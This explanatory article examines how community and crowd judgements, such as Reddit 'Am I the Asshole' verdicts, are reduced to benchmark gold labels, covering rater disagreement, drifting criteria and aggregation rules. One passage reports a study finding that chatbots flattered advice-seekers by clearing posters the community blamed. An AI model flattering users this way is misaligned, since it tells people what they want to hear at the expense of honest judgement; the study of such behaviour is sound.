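# Consensus labels and unstable label meanings in AI benchmarks built from community judgements

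## How community judgements become benchmark labels

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score and compare AI models. The answer to an arithmetic problem can be calculated, but people usually have to judge whether a comment is toxic, whether someone behaved badly, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Several people judge each question, and a rule reduces their judgements to the single answer recorded in the key. These people can agree on a word but mean different things by it, and the key does not show when this happens.

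On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and other users reply with a verdict on who was at fault. One user asked, "AITA for calling my fat friend fat after she called me a twig?" ("AITA" stands for "am I the asshole"). Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, found that 54% of the verdicts blamed the poster and 46% did not. They also used a language model to judge how certain each comment sounded. It classed 39% of the majority's comments as certain, compared with 90% of the minority's. A benchmark that uses the majority verdict would label the post "at fault" and omit both the close split and the difference in certainty.

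These numbers should be read with some care. The 54% pools two of the forum's verdicts, one that blames the poster alone and one that blames everyone involved. The certainty figures depend on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, which agreed well with human experts on a test set but was given only the text. Close votes are also more common in this collection than on the forum because Chen and colleagues oversampled them. In 105 of their 135 posts, the losing side holds at least 30%. Even so, the comments suggest a difference that the count doesn't show. One commenter leaned towards blaming the poster because the comeback was "a little harsh", but agreed that the friend had been wrong too. A commenter on the opposite side asked, "What if roles were switched?" The first seems to be judging how harsh the poster's reply was, and the second seems to be judging whether the same rule holds for both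 friends.

The post is an *item*, one thing to judge. Each user who replied with a verdict is a *rater*, and each verdict is a *community judgement*. The label with the most votes, here "at fault", is the *consensus label*, even if the vote was close. It becomes a *gold label* once a benchmark's makers treat it as the correct answer. A model's *benchmark score* summarises how well its answers match the gold labels, most simply as the percentage that match.

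### From question to score

Someone first has to write the question and the permitted answers. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), an early large collection from the same forum, asked who was in the wrong and allowed five answers: the author, the other person, everybody, nobody, or "more information needed". The researchers used pattern-matching rules to translate the forum's own abbreviations, which users had typed in their comments, into these answers. The users had never seen the question in that form. When checked by hand, the translation was mostly right, though it missed about a fifth of the requests for more information.

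A rule then combines the raters' answers into a label. *Scruples* counts each direct reply to a post as one vote and gives the post the label with the most votes. The collection holds 626,714 judgements on 32,766 anecdotes, but the median anecdote has only eight. Lourie and colleagues published the vote counts with the winning labels, so readers can at least see which votes were close.

Benchmark builders remove some items before testing any model. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted ETHICS, their test of moral knowledge, to contain clear cases rather than dilemmas. They kept Reddit posts only if they had at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. Crowd workers wrote the short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement.

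Finally, a model answers the remaining items, and a metric converts its answers into a score. For the everyday morality part of ETHICS, the metric was plain accuracy. RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, reached 90.4% on the ordinary test items and 63.4% on a set filtered to be harder. Both figures measure performance on questions people hardly disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues put about a thousand contentious posts into a separate set and tested whether they could use a model's uncertainty to distinguish these posts from the clear ones. The best of three models scored 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

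Each set of rules would treat the post about the twig differently. *Scruples* would keep it, with its vote counts, and might even give it a different label, since it would no longer count votes against everyone together with votes against the poster. ETHICS would drop it. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) would label it by the top comment alone. The paper tested whether chatbots flatter people who ask for advice, and took the top comment's verdict as the truth for 4,000 posts, half of them "at fault" and half not. On average, eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment had found fault. In those cases, clearing the poster would count as flattery whether the votes had split 54 to 46 or everyone had condemned the poster.

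Researchers still use these labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the gold label to select 2,000 posts with the verdict "You're the Asshole", and reports results on them for successive training checkpoints of language models. The score is the share of replies that comfort the poster, hedge, or accept the poster's account of events.

Forum verdicts of this kind come from people who reply for their own reasons, and researchers collect them afterwards. In crowd annotation, workers answer a question that researchers wrote. For a companion dataset to *Scruples*, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace compared each pair of actions and picked the less ethical one. Affected-group ratings come from the people a text describes or could hurt, such as the targets of a slur. Public votes between chatbots come from website visitors who read two answers to the same prompt and choose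 the better one.

Whatever the source of the judgements, reducing them to one label per item rests on the old assumption that each item has a single true label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but rejects it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She traces doubts about subjective tasks back to at least 2011, when Alm suggested that "acceptable" might suit them better than "right" and "wrong". In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least 20% of the language data they studied. Plank's term, human label variation, covers defensible differences between raters but not slips of attention. Practice has changed less than theory, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026) still describes the majority vote as standard, while objecting that it silences minorities. Three of the ten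 researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) thought that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but needed one gold label for each for the next stage of their work.

### Why raters disagree

Sometimes a rater makes a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical rater who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true but on another occasion, tired or distracted, marks it as false. Sometimes the item is ambiguous. The same paper gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could grammatically describe the bird or the cage. Raters may also hold different values. In one *Scruples* anecdote, a man shut his door on a salesperson after three words. His friend thought courtesy required him to listen, but he thought a quick refusal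 saved them both time. Finally, raters may have different ideas of what the label means. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example "Berlin decided ...", where two raters can understand the sentence the same way and still tag Berlin differently, one as a location because it is a city and the other as an organisation because here it stands for a government.

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for items that contain too little information. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) reports a taxonomy that classifies ambiguity as noise, along with sloppy work, whereas Plank counts ambiguous items among the legitimate reasons for variation. These distinctions matter because each cause needs a different fix. Training reduces errors but doesn't help with a post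 that leaves out the decisive fact, which needs more context or has to be removed. A vague label needs better instructions. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who often treated all low agreement as error and rejected the work of large numbers of raters without paying them, although disagreement on that scale more likely pointed to a fault in the task.

A vote count alone cannot tell the causes apart. Suppose five raters split three to two. Two of them may have slipped, or the item may bear both readings; two may care more about kindness than the others do, or may use the label for something else. The count is three to two in every case. Chew and colleagues make the difficulty precise. They treat the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as the outcome of several quantities:

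$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here μ is the reading of the item that raters share, δ is this rater's stable departure from it, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the rater's general tendency (strict or lenient, careful or careless), and σ is a passing lapse. In a single round of votes, each rater sees each item once, so a lapse looks the same as a stable departure in the data. A second round can separate them, since lapses tend not to recur. Even repeated rounds do not show whether raters differ in their values or in what they take the label to mean, because δ includes both. Separating those requires asking the raters for their reasons.

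The VariErr dataset allows part of this test. Four raters judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second followed from the first, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations blind. Chew and colleagues first counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus. By that definition, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. They then counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. By that definition, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. They had identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, so part of the contrast may come from how they defined ambiguity. The results still suggest that many labels counted as errors because they differ from the majority are judgements that the raters who gave them would defend two months later.

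*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, asked its raters why they had disagreed, which their original votes did not show. Depending on the question, the raters had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments. After they corrected slips and marked answers that could both be true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the raters read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

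### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to measure. The post about the twig raises separate concerns about each. If the forum as a whole is split 54 to 46 and 215 independent voters reply (the median number of verdicts in the collection of Chen and colleagues), the minority side will come out ahead by chance about one time in eight. More voters would fix that problem, but no number of them would establish that "at fault" means what the benchmark's user takes it to mean.

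Annotation teams mostly check reliability, usually by having several raters label the same items and reporting an agreement coefficient. They seldom have the same rater label an item twice, which would show directly whether that person's use of a label drifts. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported this repeat check. One of their interviewees argued that it matters most for subjective tasks, because a rater's understanding of the concept changes during the work.

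Changes that increase agreement can also make labels less valid. Another interviewee was marking sexual stereotypes in trial transcripts, where lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupt each other. The team decided to label longer stretches of text so that raters would agree more. A remark made three times in an exchange then counted only once, although she pointed out that a jury is likely to be more affected by a remark it hears repeatedly.

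*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a similar result in an experiment where the raters were language models. The researchers looked for clauses in the scoring instructions that the models read differently, and clarified them without consulting any human labels. The models then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Without human labels, the researchers could not check which reading the human raters had used, so a clarification could lead the models to agree on a different one.

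*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example of a term without a settled meaning.

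## How one label comes to carry several meanings

Suppose three people read a chatbot's reply and all label it "harmful". One thinks the reply is false, another thinks it insults the user, and the third thinks its advice would be risky to follow. Each would deny that the reply has the other two faults. The dataset records a unanimous label, although only one of the three people sees each fault.

| Question | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Yes votes |
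|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it false? | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| Is it insulting? | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| Is it risky? | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Is it harmful? | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

Each of the first three questions is a *criterion*, a yes/no question that the choice of a label depends on. A rater's *label meaning* is the set of criteria they apply when choosing the label. A label's meaning is *unstable* when different raters, or the same rater at different times, use different criteria for the same label.

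Votes like these can arise in two ways. The raters may share a broad definition, under which a reply is harmful if it is false, insulting or risky, and disagree only about which of these faults the reply has. Or each rater may use a narrow definition that covers only one fault. A second reply would help distinguish the two cases, for instance one that contains an obvious factual error but is polite and has no consequences. Raters who share the broad definition would all call it harmful. If they use narrow definitions, only one of the three would, and the majority label would be "not harmful". In that case, a benchmark that keeps only items with high agreement, as ETHICS did, would keep the first reply, on which the raters were unanimous, and drop the second, which showed that their definitions differed.

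Researchers who collect explanations with labels find something similar in real data. Much of this work concerns natural language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted raters' explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. Raters often reached the same label through different kinds of reasoning, though those who reasoned in the same way were very likely to choose the same label.

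The same person can also give the same label for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which five raters judged statements against a text and against a picture. The researchers compared the raters' explanations for 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two. The rater's label stayed the same in 391 of the 850 pairs of judgements, and in 157 of those the reason changed. Since the evidence had changed too, this does not show that anyone redefined the label.

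### Vague criteria and overlapping categories

Often nobody has defined the limits of a criterion. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt* that comprehensive guidelines can be impractical to write even for seemingly simple concepts, and that raters fill the gaps differently.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, met this problem when they tried to label sentences in sales documents by the reason each gives a buyer to buy. Procurement experts had agreed on the categories but still read individual sentences differently. One expert read "We are deploying more police officers in the city" as a point about safety, another read it as being about residents' well-being, and another connected it to the economy, since a safer city attracts tourists. The team then made a rule to count only benefits stated in the sentence. Under that rule, "automated incident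 workflows" is not a claim about saving time, although a buyer would probably take it as one.

The rule leaves some boundaries unclear. A sentence meets one of the team's criteria, "mandatory requirement", if it presents an action as necessary to avoid danger or sanctions, or to guarantee minimum protection. Rair and colleagues note that raters still have to decide whether "mandatory" means required by law, by contract or for operations.

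Overlapping categories cause a different problem. "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" contains a claim about performance and a claim about user experience. Two raters can agree that it contains both and still choose different labels, because the task allows only one label and has no rule for which claim takes priority. They need such a rule, or permission to use both labels; sharper definitions of "performance" and "experience" would not help them.

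Sometimes a label carries several meanings because people disagree about the concept it names. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. People generally agree that such a concept is important but disagree about what it looks like. Justice is a standard example, and the paper adds sentiment, which benchmarks often treat as a scale from positive to negative that anyone can read off a text. The researchers asked 46 practitioners, most of them academics, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently the field defines eight language tasks. Language inference had the lowest average, 3.93, followed by sentiment analysis at 4.28, while machine translation had the highest, 5.26. These ratings are impressions, since the researchers did not find it feasible to compare the respondents' own definitions.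 But if people in the field hold different concepts of sentiment, anyone writing a clearer guideline for raters has to choose one of them.

A benchmark can also change the concept it tests. Subramonian and colleagues argue that SQuAD, a popular collection of questions about short passages, shifted researchers' idea of question answering from an open-ended search for information towards reading comprehension.

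### Opinion or rule

A rater asked "Is this post hateful?" could give their own opinion or apply somebody else's definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call annotation *descriptive* if it encourages raters to give their own views and *prescriptive* if it asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

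They tested how much the instructions matter by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group got the same question as the prescriptive group but only a short definition. The table gives each group's average agreement and its Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

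| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most relevant one for benchmark builders. Its raters were told to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than raters who were giving their opinions, and the posts that raters disagreed on did not differ systematically between the two groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with so little guidance fall back on their own views. A dataset made this way contains mostly opinions, although its question makes it look prescriptive.

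In a descriptive task, the three reasons for calling the reply harmful are part of what the researcher wants to know, and merging them into one label loses that information. In a prescriptive task, the differing reasons indicate a problem. If the policy counts only risky advice as harmful, either two raters have misapplied it or the policy is unclear, and someone should find out which. Röttger and colleagues complain that the makers of most language datasets did not decide which kind of task they wanted, so the labels represent neither an interpretable range of opinion nor one consistent view.

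Both approaches are hard to carry out well. Describing a population's views takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 raters judge only 15 examples. Prescriptive guidelines can never cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Someone must also choose which view the guidelines encode, and may overlook minorities. The high agreement in the experiment shows that raters could apply one rule consistently, but not that the rule was good.

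Even when guidelines are good, the data usually doesn't show which one a rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally report only the label. If a policy listed falsehood, insult and danger as separate grounds for "harmful", three raters could each apply a different one, and the data would contain three identical entries. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. It found only one earlier project that had required raters to name the guideline, a study of antisemitic posts.

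### Criteria that change as raters work

A rater's idea of a label can also change as they work. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues call this *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). Someone sorting pictures into "cat" and "not cat" may have no view about lions or cat posters until one comes up. Once they decide, their earlier labels may no longer fit their new idea of "cat".

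In a 2016 conference talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi reported that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37. Six of the nine changed significantly more labels in one direction than in the other. Random slips would tend to go both ways, so these six had probably moved the boundary of the category, though the counts cannot show whether they had adopted a new criterion or become stricter about an old one.

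As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues propose a tool that lets raters put doubtful items into named groups, such as "lions", within the main categories. A rater who later decides where those items belong can move the whole group at once. In their experiments, people using this tool revised more of their labels and were more consistent than people using ordinary labelling.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports similar changes among people who evaluate language models for a living. Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to design automatic checks for a model that extracted entity names from 100 tweets. They marked the model's outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues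 call this *criteria drift*.

Some participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, while others changed what an existing criterion meant. Two of the latter had a "proper noun" criterion and at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. The criterion kept its name, so a reader of the finished data could not tell which grades came from the strict version. Consistent grades can also hide a change of mind, as when one participant gave bad grades to some outputs he or she did not think were bad in order to match earlier grades.

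The practitioners also used the same words to mean different things. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character. That check matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

Shankar and colleagues studied nine people doing one task in sessions of about an hour. Their examples support the claim that criteria written in advance will probably need revision, and that earlier labels then need another look. The study is limited evidence for their stronger conclusion that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged outputs.

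Raters' judgements can drift even when their criteria stay the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports a study in which scientists rated research ideas in two waves. Their overall leniency changed between the waves, but the weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. The researchers had tuned an AI evaluator on the first wave's ratings and used it to select ideas for the second, and the apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in leniency. Since the raters seem to have kept the same criteria, this drift calls for recalibration rather than a new definition.

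### Counting the votes on each criterion

Rair and colleagues developed a way to look for these problems before anyone settles on gold labels. They ask every rater a yes/no question about each criterion, rather than asking only for a category. They then measure how often raters disagree about a criterion and how often several criteria apply to the same item.

The study used nine criteria for sales documents, three for each of three categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, and obligation and safety. A sentence that meets none of the criteria belongs to a fourth category, "non-persuasive". Five language models rated 4,699 sentences, mostly French, from 65 documents of five companies: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B. The study's statistics include no human ratings on the nine criteria.

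Let $y_{saq}$ be 1 if rater $a$ answers yes to criterion $q$ for sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. With $A$ raters, the number of yes votes is

$$v_{sq} = \sum_{a=1}^{A} y_{saq}$$

A criterion counts as engaged on a sentence if at least $t$ raters answer yes. The sentences on which it is engaged form its focus set:

$$\Omega_{q,t} = \{s : v_{sq} \ge t\}$$

The focus set exists because most criteria rarely apply. For example, only 131 sentences got a yes from any of the five models on whether they claim financial gain. All five agreed on this criterion for 98% of the whole collection, nearly always because they all answered no. They all answered yes for only 31% of the 131 sentences.

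The *conditional vote distribution* then gives the share of the focus set that received exactly $k$ yes votes:

$$\pi_q(k \mid t) = \frac{|\{s \in \Omega_{q,t} : v_{sq} = k\}|}{|\Omega_{q,t}|}$$

With five raters and $t = 1$, Rair and colleagues divide this distribution into unanimous yes votes, lopsided splits (four to one either way) and near ties (three to two either way). They treat near ties as the main sign of an unstable criterion. At this threshold, a single mistaken yes is enough to put a sentence in the focus set, but the sentence then counts as a lopsided split, not a near tie.

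To see how criteria run together, they calculate a *directed overlap*, the share of the sentences engaging one criterion, $q$, that also engage another, $r$:

$$D_t(q, r) = \frac{|\Omega_{q,t} \cap \Omega_{r,t}|}{|\Omega_{q,t}|}$$

The direction matters because one criterion may apply almost only where a broader one does. Finally, let $m_{s,t}$ be the number of categories, leaving out "non-persuasive", for which sentence $s$ engages at least one criterion. A sentence is covered if that number is at least one, and the category overlap is the share of covered sentences for which it is two or more:

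$$\mathrm{Overlap}_t = \frac{|\{s : m_{s,t} \ge 2\}|}{|\{s : m_{s,t} \ge 1\}|}$$

For the harmful reply, each of the three criteria has one yes vote out of three. With $t = 1$, all three are engaged, and if each belongs to a different category, the reply counts as an overlap of three categories. With $t = 2$, none is engaged and the reply is not covered, although every rater called it harmful. Rair and colleagues chose $t = 1$ for their main analysis for this kind of reason, since a higher threshold removes defensible minority readings.

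The results for the sales documents varied a good deal between criteria. The table shows the three criteria with the most near ties and, for comparison, the one with the most unanimous yes votes.

| Criterion | Sentences engaging it | Near ties | Lopsided splits | All five yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | 482 | 38.2% | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| User well-being | 458 | 35.8% | 48.3% | 15.9% |
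| Brand reputation | 826 | 34.0% | 52.3% | 13.7% |
| Perceived quality | 1,130 | 23.3% | 31.9% | 44.9% |

Rair and colleagues suggest that perceived quality is easier because writers often signal it with words such as "premium", whereas a reader usually has to infer a benefit to well-being. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper's robustness checks give other near-tie rates for what appears to be the same set-up, such as 27% and 46% for well-being. But mandatory requirement and brand reputation are among the three least stable criteria in every version.

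Overlap between categories was also common. Of the 1,951 covered sentences, 870 (44.6%) engaged criteria from at least two categories. The share was still 36.4% when a criterion counted only with yes votes from three of the five models. About a quarter of covered sentences engaged four or more criteria.

The clearest example of directed overlap involves operational efficiency and perceived quality. Of the 443 sentences that engaged operational efficiency, 95% also engaged perceived quality, but only 37% of the sentences that engaged perceived quality also engaged operational efficiency. The experts had put these criteria in different categories, so nearly every sentence about efficiency fit two labels.

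To check the results against human judgement, five procurement experts assigned categories to 389 sentences, some of them twice. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.28. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the covered sentences, and the models' answers also activated this pair together most often, on 83.8%. Experience and safety overlapped more often than performance and safety in the models' answers (50.7% against 44.4%), but the experts split slightly less often between experience and safety (14.9% against 16.5%). The human check therefore supports the finding that the boundary between performance and user experience is the worst, but it provides little evidence about individual criteria, because the experts assigned only categories.

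### What a split vote leaves open

A three-to-two vote on a criterion is as hard to interpret as one on a label. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their statistics whether a split comes from a vague criterion or a reasonable difference over the sentence. They nevertheless attribute much of the disagreement about "mandatory requirement" to a gap in its definition. This explanation is plausible because "mandatory" can mean several things, but it is based on their reading of the criterion, and the votes would look the same if it were wrong.

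Clearer instructions don't reveal why raters disagree either. Agreement rose sharply when Röttger and colleagues gave raters detailed guidelines, but it would have risen whether the guidelines cleared up confusion or led raters to set aside their differing convictions. It would help to know whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four raters in VariErr, the language inference dataset with explanations, used the labels in different proportions and had recognisable styles of explanation. These habits are evidence against carelessness, but raters who consistently misread the instructions could show them too.

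Using models as raters makes the split votes harder to interpret. Qwen answered yes to the brand reputation question for 3.2% of all sentences and GPT-4.1-mini for 13.0%, so some of the near ties may come from one model's general tendency to answer no. Rair and colleagues added a sixth model and repeated the analysis, leaving out one of the six each time. They mostly found the same unstable criteria, so it is unlikely that a single model produced the pattern. This check cannot show that people would split on the same questions. Human disagreement is interesting because it may reflect a legitimate difference of values, an idea that is hard to apply to five models.

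Revising a criterion may also move the problem elsewhere. The researchers found two kinds of evidence in the sentences that engaged brand reputation. Some sentences mentioned certificates or awards, which a reader can verify, and others only suggested a good image. The experts made a new criterion for the verifiable kind and merged the rest with perceived quality. The new criterion had a smaller share of near ties than the old one (28.6% against 34.0%), but it applied to only 84 sentences, and all five models answered yes for 16.7% of those. The share of near ties rose from 23.3% for perceived quality to 32.0% for the merged criterion.

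This subdivision has no natural stopping point. "Risky" could mean dangerous to health or likely to lose money, so three raters who all answered yes to it might again mean different things. Rair and colleagues warn against treating unanimity as the goal, because raters can all misapply a badly written criterion in the same way.

### Does difficult wording explain the disagreement?

The wording of the items may instead cause most of the disagreement, while the label is clear enough. Language inference is a good test of this because formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, describes exactly how some words affect what follows from a sentence. "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", so replacing "dogs" with a more general word is safe. "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark", but it does imply "No puppies bark". Words such as "no", "few", "most" and "only" can make the usual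 step to a more general word unsafe. If raters disagree mainly because they lose track of the logic, sentences with these words should divide them much more than other sentences do.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every item. A program classified the second sentence of each pair by whether it contained such words. Choi measured disagreement with entropy:

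$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of raters who chose label $i$. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.585 when the three labels are equally common.

Sentences with these words tended to attract more disagreement. A randomly chosen sentence with them has higher entropy than a randomly chosen sentence without them roughly 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The size of this effect is uncertain because the program sometimes misclassified sentences. If its mistakes fell on the most divisive sentences, the real difference could be negligible.

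The wording of an individual item explained very little of the disagreement about it. The classification accounted for 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy. A predictor that also used counts of negations, quantifiers and similar words could distinguish a high-disagreement item from a low-disagreement one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among items that came with explanations, those with logically difficult words were only slightly more likely to have at least one explanation that cited a logical conflict (23.3%, compared with 20.7% of the other items).

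One of the most divisive pairs in the paper contains none of the difficult words. The first sentence is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the second is "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Of 100 raters, 25 thought the second followed from the first, 26 thought it contradicted the first, and 49 chose neither. A rater who counts what a speaker hints at might decide that the second follows, because "can be" suggests that some offices are not helpful. A rater who accepts only what must be true would choose neither. These two raters would understand the sentences in the same way but disagree about what "follows" means.

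The votes fit that explanation but cannot confirm it. Choi rules out one kind of wording as the main source of disagreement, at least as far as a program that looks for particular words can detect it. The disagreement could still come from different ideas of the label, but also from background knowledge, other features of the sentences or ordinary mistakes. ChaosNLI also contains only items on which the original five raters had split three to two, or nearly so, which may have weakened the relationship between wording and disagreement. Choi had no data on how individual raters behaved across items, so the analysis could not test whether some consistently used a looser standard for "follows" than others.

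## How the aggregation rule chooses the label

Suppose two people quarrel, one of them describes the quarrel on a forum, and 100 users each reply with a verdict. Of these, 36 blame the poster, 30 blame the other party, 22 blame nobody, 8 blame everybody, and 4 ask for more information. An aggregation rule is meant to turn these verdicts into one label. Depending on the rule, the post could get any of three labels or none.

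| Rule | Label for the post |
|---|---|
| Plurality among the five answers | poster at fault |
| Simple majority among the five answers | none |
| Simple majority after merging the answers into "poster at fault" and "not at fault" | not at fault |
| Two-thirds supermajority, with or without merging | none |
| Unanimity | none |
| Verdict of the most upvoted comment, if it blames everybody | everybody at fault |

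### Counting the votes

*Plurality*, the rule *Scruples* used, takes one answer from each rater and returns the most common one. The rule sets no minimum for the winning answer, so 36 votes are enough to blame the poster here, although 52 commenters cleared the poster by blaming the other party or nobody. Plurality also treats all answers as equally different, so two answers that agree on the point that matters to the benchmark split the vote, and a third can win.

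A *simple majority* rule returns a label only if more than half the raters chose it. With two possible answers, it gives the same label as plurality except in ties, but with five it often gives no label.

Benchmark builders can avoid this by merging answers before counting them. "Poster at fault" then gets the 36 votes against the poster and the 8 against everybody, for a total of 44. "Not at fault" gets 30 plus 22, or 52, and the four requests for more information count for neither side. The merged vote clears the poster, although the individual votes are the same. Merging is reasonable if the differences within each group don't matter for the benchmark's purpose. They don't matter if the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise that the poster did something wrong, but they do if it tests whether the model can tell who owes whom an apology.

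The result also depends on which answers the builders merge. If they ask whether the other party was at fault, 38 commenters say yes and 58 say no. If they ask whether anyone was at fault, 74 say yes and 22 say no. Majority voting therefore produces inconsistent labels, with someone at fault but neither of the two people at fault.

A *supermajority* rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) includes labels made with a 70% threshold, and items that miss it are labelled as disagreement. The dataset has one version with four degrees of plausibility and another that merges them into "plausible" and "implausible". Suppose ten raters judge an item, and four choose the highest degree, four the next highest and two a low one. The four-way version would record disagreement, while the two-way version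 would record "plausible" with 80% support, because eight raters agree that the item is plausible and differ only on the degree.

Unanimity is the strictest threshold, and it lets one careless rater block a label. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, in which five raters judged statements against texts and pictures, reports the votes on 225 picture items. A majority agreed on 217 items, at least four raters on 160, and all five on 92. A benchmark built from these votes could therefore contain from 92 to 217 items, depending on the threshold, and the excluded items would not be a random selection.

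Some rules require less than a majority. GoEmotions is a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with as many emotions as they liked. Its makers kept a tag if at least two raters had chosen it. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked up the raw votes for the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" The five raters had chosen excitement, joy, approval, relief, admiration, gratitude and desire. Only "approval" got two votes, so it became the label, although the other three raters had not chosen it. A language model trained on such labels predicted them better than 87% of the individual raters did. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had at best learned the aggregation rule, not a general understanding of emotion.

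Votes can also have different weights. If each comment counts once for every upvote, a single comment with 5,000 upvotes outweighs 99 comments with 40 each. A top-comment rule discards the other 99. The forum itself uses the top-comment rule, as did Cheng and colleagues' test of flattery in chatbots. Both rules count an upvote as a vote for the verdict, but people may upvote a comment because it is funny or because it was the first one they saw.

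With *expert adjudication*, one or more specialists label the contested items, or all of them. This suits a benchmark whose makers specifically want the expert's reading. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) compares three sets of gold labels for a collection of radical online content: an expert's, the majority's, and those from MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between the MACE and majority labels but only 0.70 between the MACE and expert labels, so in this dataset, changing who judged made more difference than changing how the votes were combined.

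### Majorities that contradict each other

The majorities in the forum example were inconsistent because the 74 commenters who blamed somebody disagreed about whom to blame. Majorities can also be inconsistent when a label depends on several criteria. Suppose a chatbot's reply counts as "dangerous advice" under a policy only if it is wrong and following it could injure someone. Three raters judge one reply.

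| | Is it wrong? | Could it injure someone? | Is it dangerous advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | no | no |
| Rater B | no | yes | no |
| Rater C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

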